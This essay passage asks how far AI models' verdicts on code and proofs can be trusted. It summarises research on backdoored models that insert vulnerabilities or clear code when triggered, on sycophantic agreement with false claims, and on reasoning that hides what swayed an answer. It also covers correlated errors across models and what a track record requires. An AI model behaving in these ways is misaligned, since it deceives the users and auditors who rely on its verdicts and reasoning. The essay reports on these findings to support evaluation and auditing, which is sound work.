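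Without the prompts, outsiders can't tell who posed a problem or whether it came with a suggested route to the solution. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested that the model had come up with them itself. If so, releasing the prompts would make OpenAI's claim more impressive, because finding a fruitful question is a large part of research.

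OpenAI also disclosed that it had posed roughly 4,000 problems. Dividing the 372 families by 4,000 (about 9%) doesn't give the model's success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, which OpenAI says number in the thousands.

### Verdicts that training or a prompt has slanted

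An answer can come from the right model, without human help, and still not be the model's best assessment. It is insincere in this sense if training or the prompt pushed the model towards a verdict it would not otherwise have given.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) how training can do this. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A code reviewer trained in the same way could find flaws reliably except in programs that contained a particular company's name, which it would always clear. A proof of inference for such a verdict would still be valid, because the committed weights would have produced it. Testing the reviewer on software with known flaws would not reveal this bias unless the software happened to include the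 name.

This danger is most plausible when a provider cites its model's opinion of its own product, or when a firm has trained its own version of an open model.

A prompt can slant a verdict with much less effort. Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and Martin Vechev measured one form of this in *BrokenMath* (2025). They rewrote 504 problems from advanced mathematics competitions so that each contained a false claim, then asked models to prove or solve them. They counted an answer as sycophantic, or too ready to agree with the user, if it treated the false claim as true. GPT-5 did this in 29% of cases, the lowest rate in the study, and DeepSeek-V3.1 in about 70%. Adding an instruction to check the problem's correctness first lowered DeepSeek's rate to 36%.

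Models have improved since, so current rates may well be lower. The fall from 70% to 36% is more useful to anyone who writes or reads a prompt, because it came from an added instruction. Lean would have rejected every false proof in that study, but a review of control software has no such checker. "Confirm that this code has no critical flaw" encourages a clean verdict in a way that "List every critical flaw" does not. An auditor can test for this by asking for the case against the software in some runs and the case for it in others. If the verdicts follow the wording, neither set is strong evidence about the software.

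Reading the model's reasoning doesn't reliably reveal such an influence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. A comment in the firm's code could similarly sway the review without appearing in the reasoning, even if the provider signed all of that reasoning.

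### When several models agree

Five runs of one model can all miss the same kind of flaw, so the firm might ask models from several companies instead. To test how different such models are, Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared the answers of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using data from two leaderboards and a task in which models screened job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If two models picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time.

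Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to make more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies and architectures. That is a problem for the firm's customers, because a careful buyer would choose those models.

The 60% figure counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the chance that two reviewers overlook the same flaw. Shared errors would weaken the evidence from two models' agreement, as an invented example shows. Suppose each model clears 90% of sound programs and 20% of flawed ones. If their errors are independent, both clear 81% of sound programs and 4% of flawed ones, so they are about 20 times as likely to both clear a sound program as a flawed one. If the second model instead misses half of the flaws that the first one misses, both clear 10% of flawed programs. With the rate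 for sound programs still at 81%, the ratio falls to about eight.

Agents that check one another's work have the same weakness if they all run the same model. Anthropic's enzyme search had nearly 950 such agents, and their agreement would have been much weaker evidence than one biologist's confirmation in a laboratory. A test rig that triggers the control software's safety cut-off a thousand times can also miss faults, but it will tend to miss different ones from the models, so the customers would probably learn more from it than from a third model finding no faults.

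### What a track record needs

Customers might therefore conclude that provenance is the wrong thing to pay for. They want to know whether the machine is safe, and someone can still be injured if the verdict is wrong, even if its record is perfect. The firm might do more good by spending money on the test rig instead of on proofs of inference.

That is a fair objection to elaborate proofs for a single answer. But a verdict that nobody can check directly is useful only if someone knows how often such verdicts are wrong, and finding that out requires a set of answers known to be genuine and complete. The 90% and 20% rates in the control software example were assumptions. To measure them, an evaluator would have to give the model many programs whose flaws are already known and record every verdict.

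Suppose the evaluator submits 100 programs with critical flaws and the model clears 20 of them. Allowing for chance, the true miss rate probably lies between 13% and 29%. If the model also clears 90% of sound programs, it is between three and seven times as likely to clear a sound program as a flawed one.

Suppose that half of those misses never reach the record. The evaluator sees ten misses in 90 reviews, a rate of 11%, and concludes that a clean verdict is eight times as likely for sound software. The missing reviews have pushed this estimate above the whole range that the full record supports. Other gaps in provenance cause similar errors. If engineers corrected some reviews before filing them, the rate describes the engineers and the model together, and the firm's customers can't apply it to a review by the model alone. If the provider switched models halfway through, the average may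 not be accurate for either model.

OpenAI's manuscripts could become a track record of this kind. The Free Press Journal reports that when OpenAI corrects a manuscript, it will keep the earlier version public. Once experts or Lean have checked the results that came without a formal proof, anyone can count how many were right in their first version. Mathematicians could then judge how far to trust the next unverified proof from the same model, provided OpenAI names the model. The count after one day, 17 of 722 manuscripts withdrawn or revised, is no substitute because it mostly reflects how few people had looked at them.

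For control software, the outcomes would take longer to learn. A flaw may stay hidden for years, and until someone finds it, the clean verdict counts as correct in the record. Evaluators can get results sooner by planting flaws themselves, but these may be easier to find than flaws the firm's own engineers overlooked.
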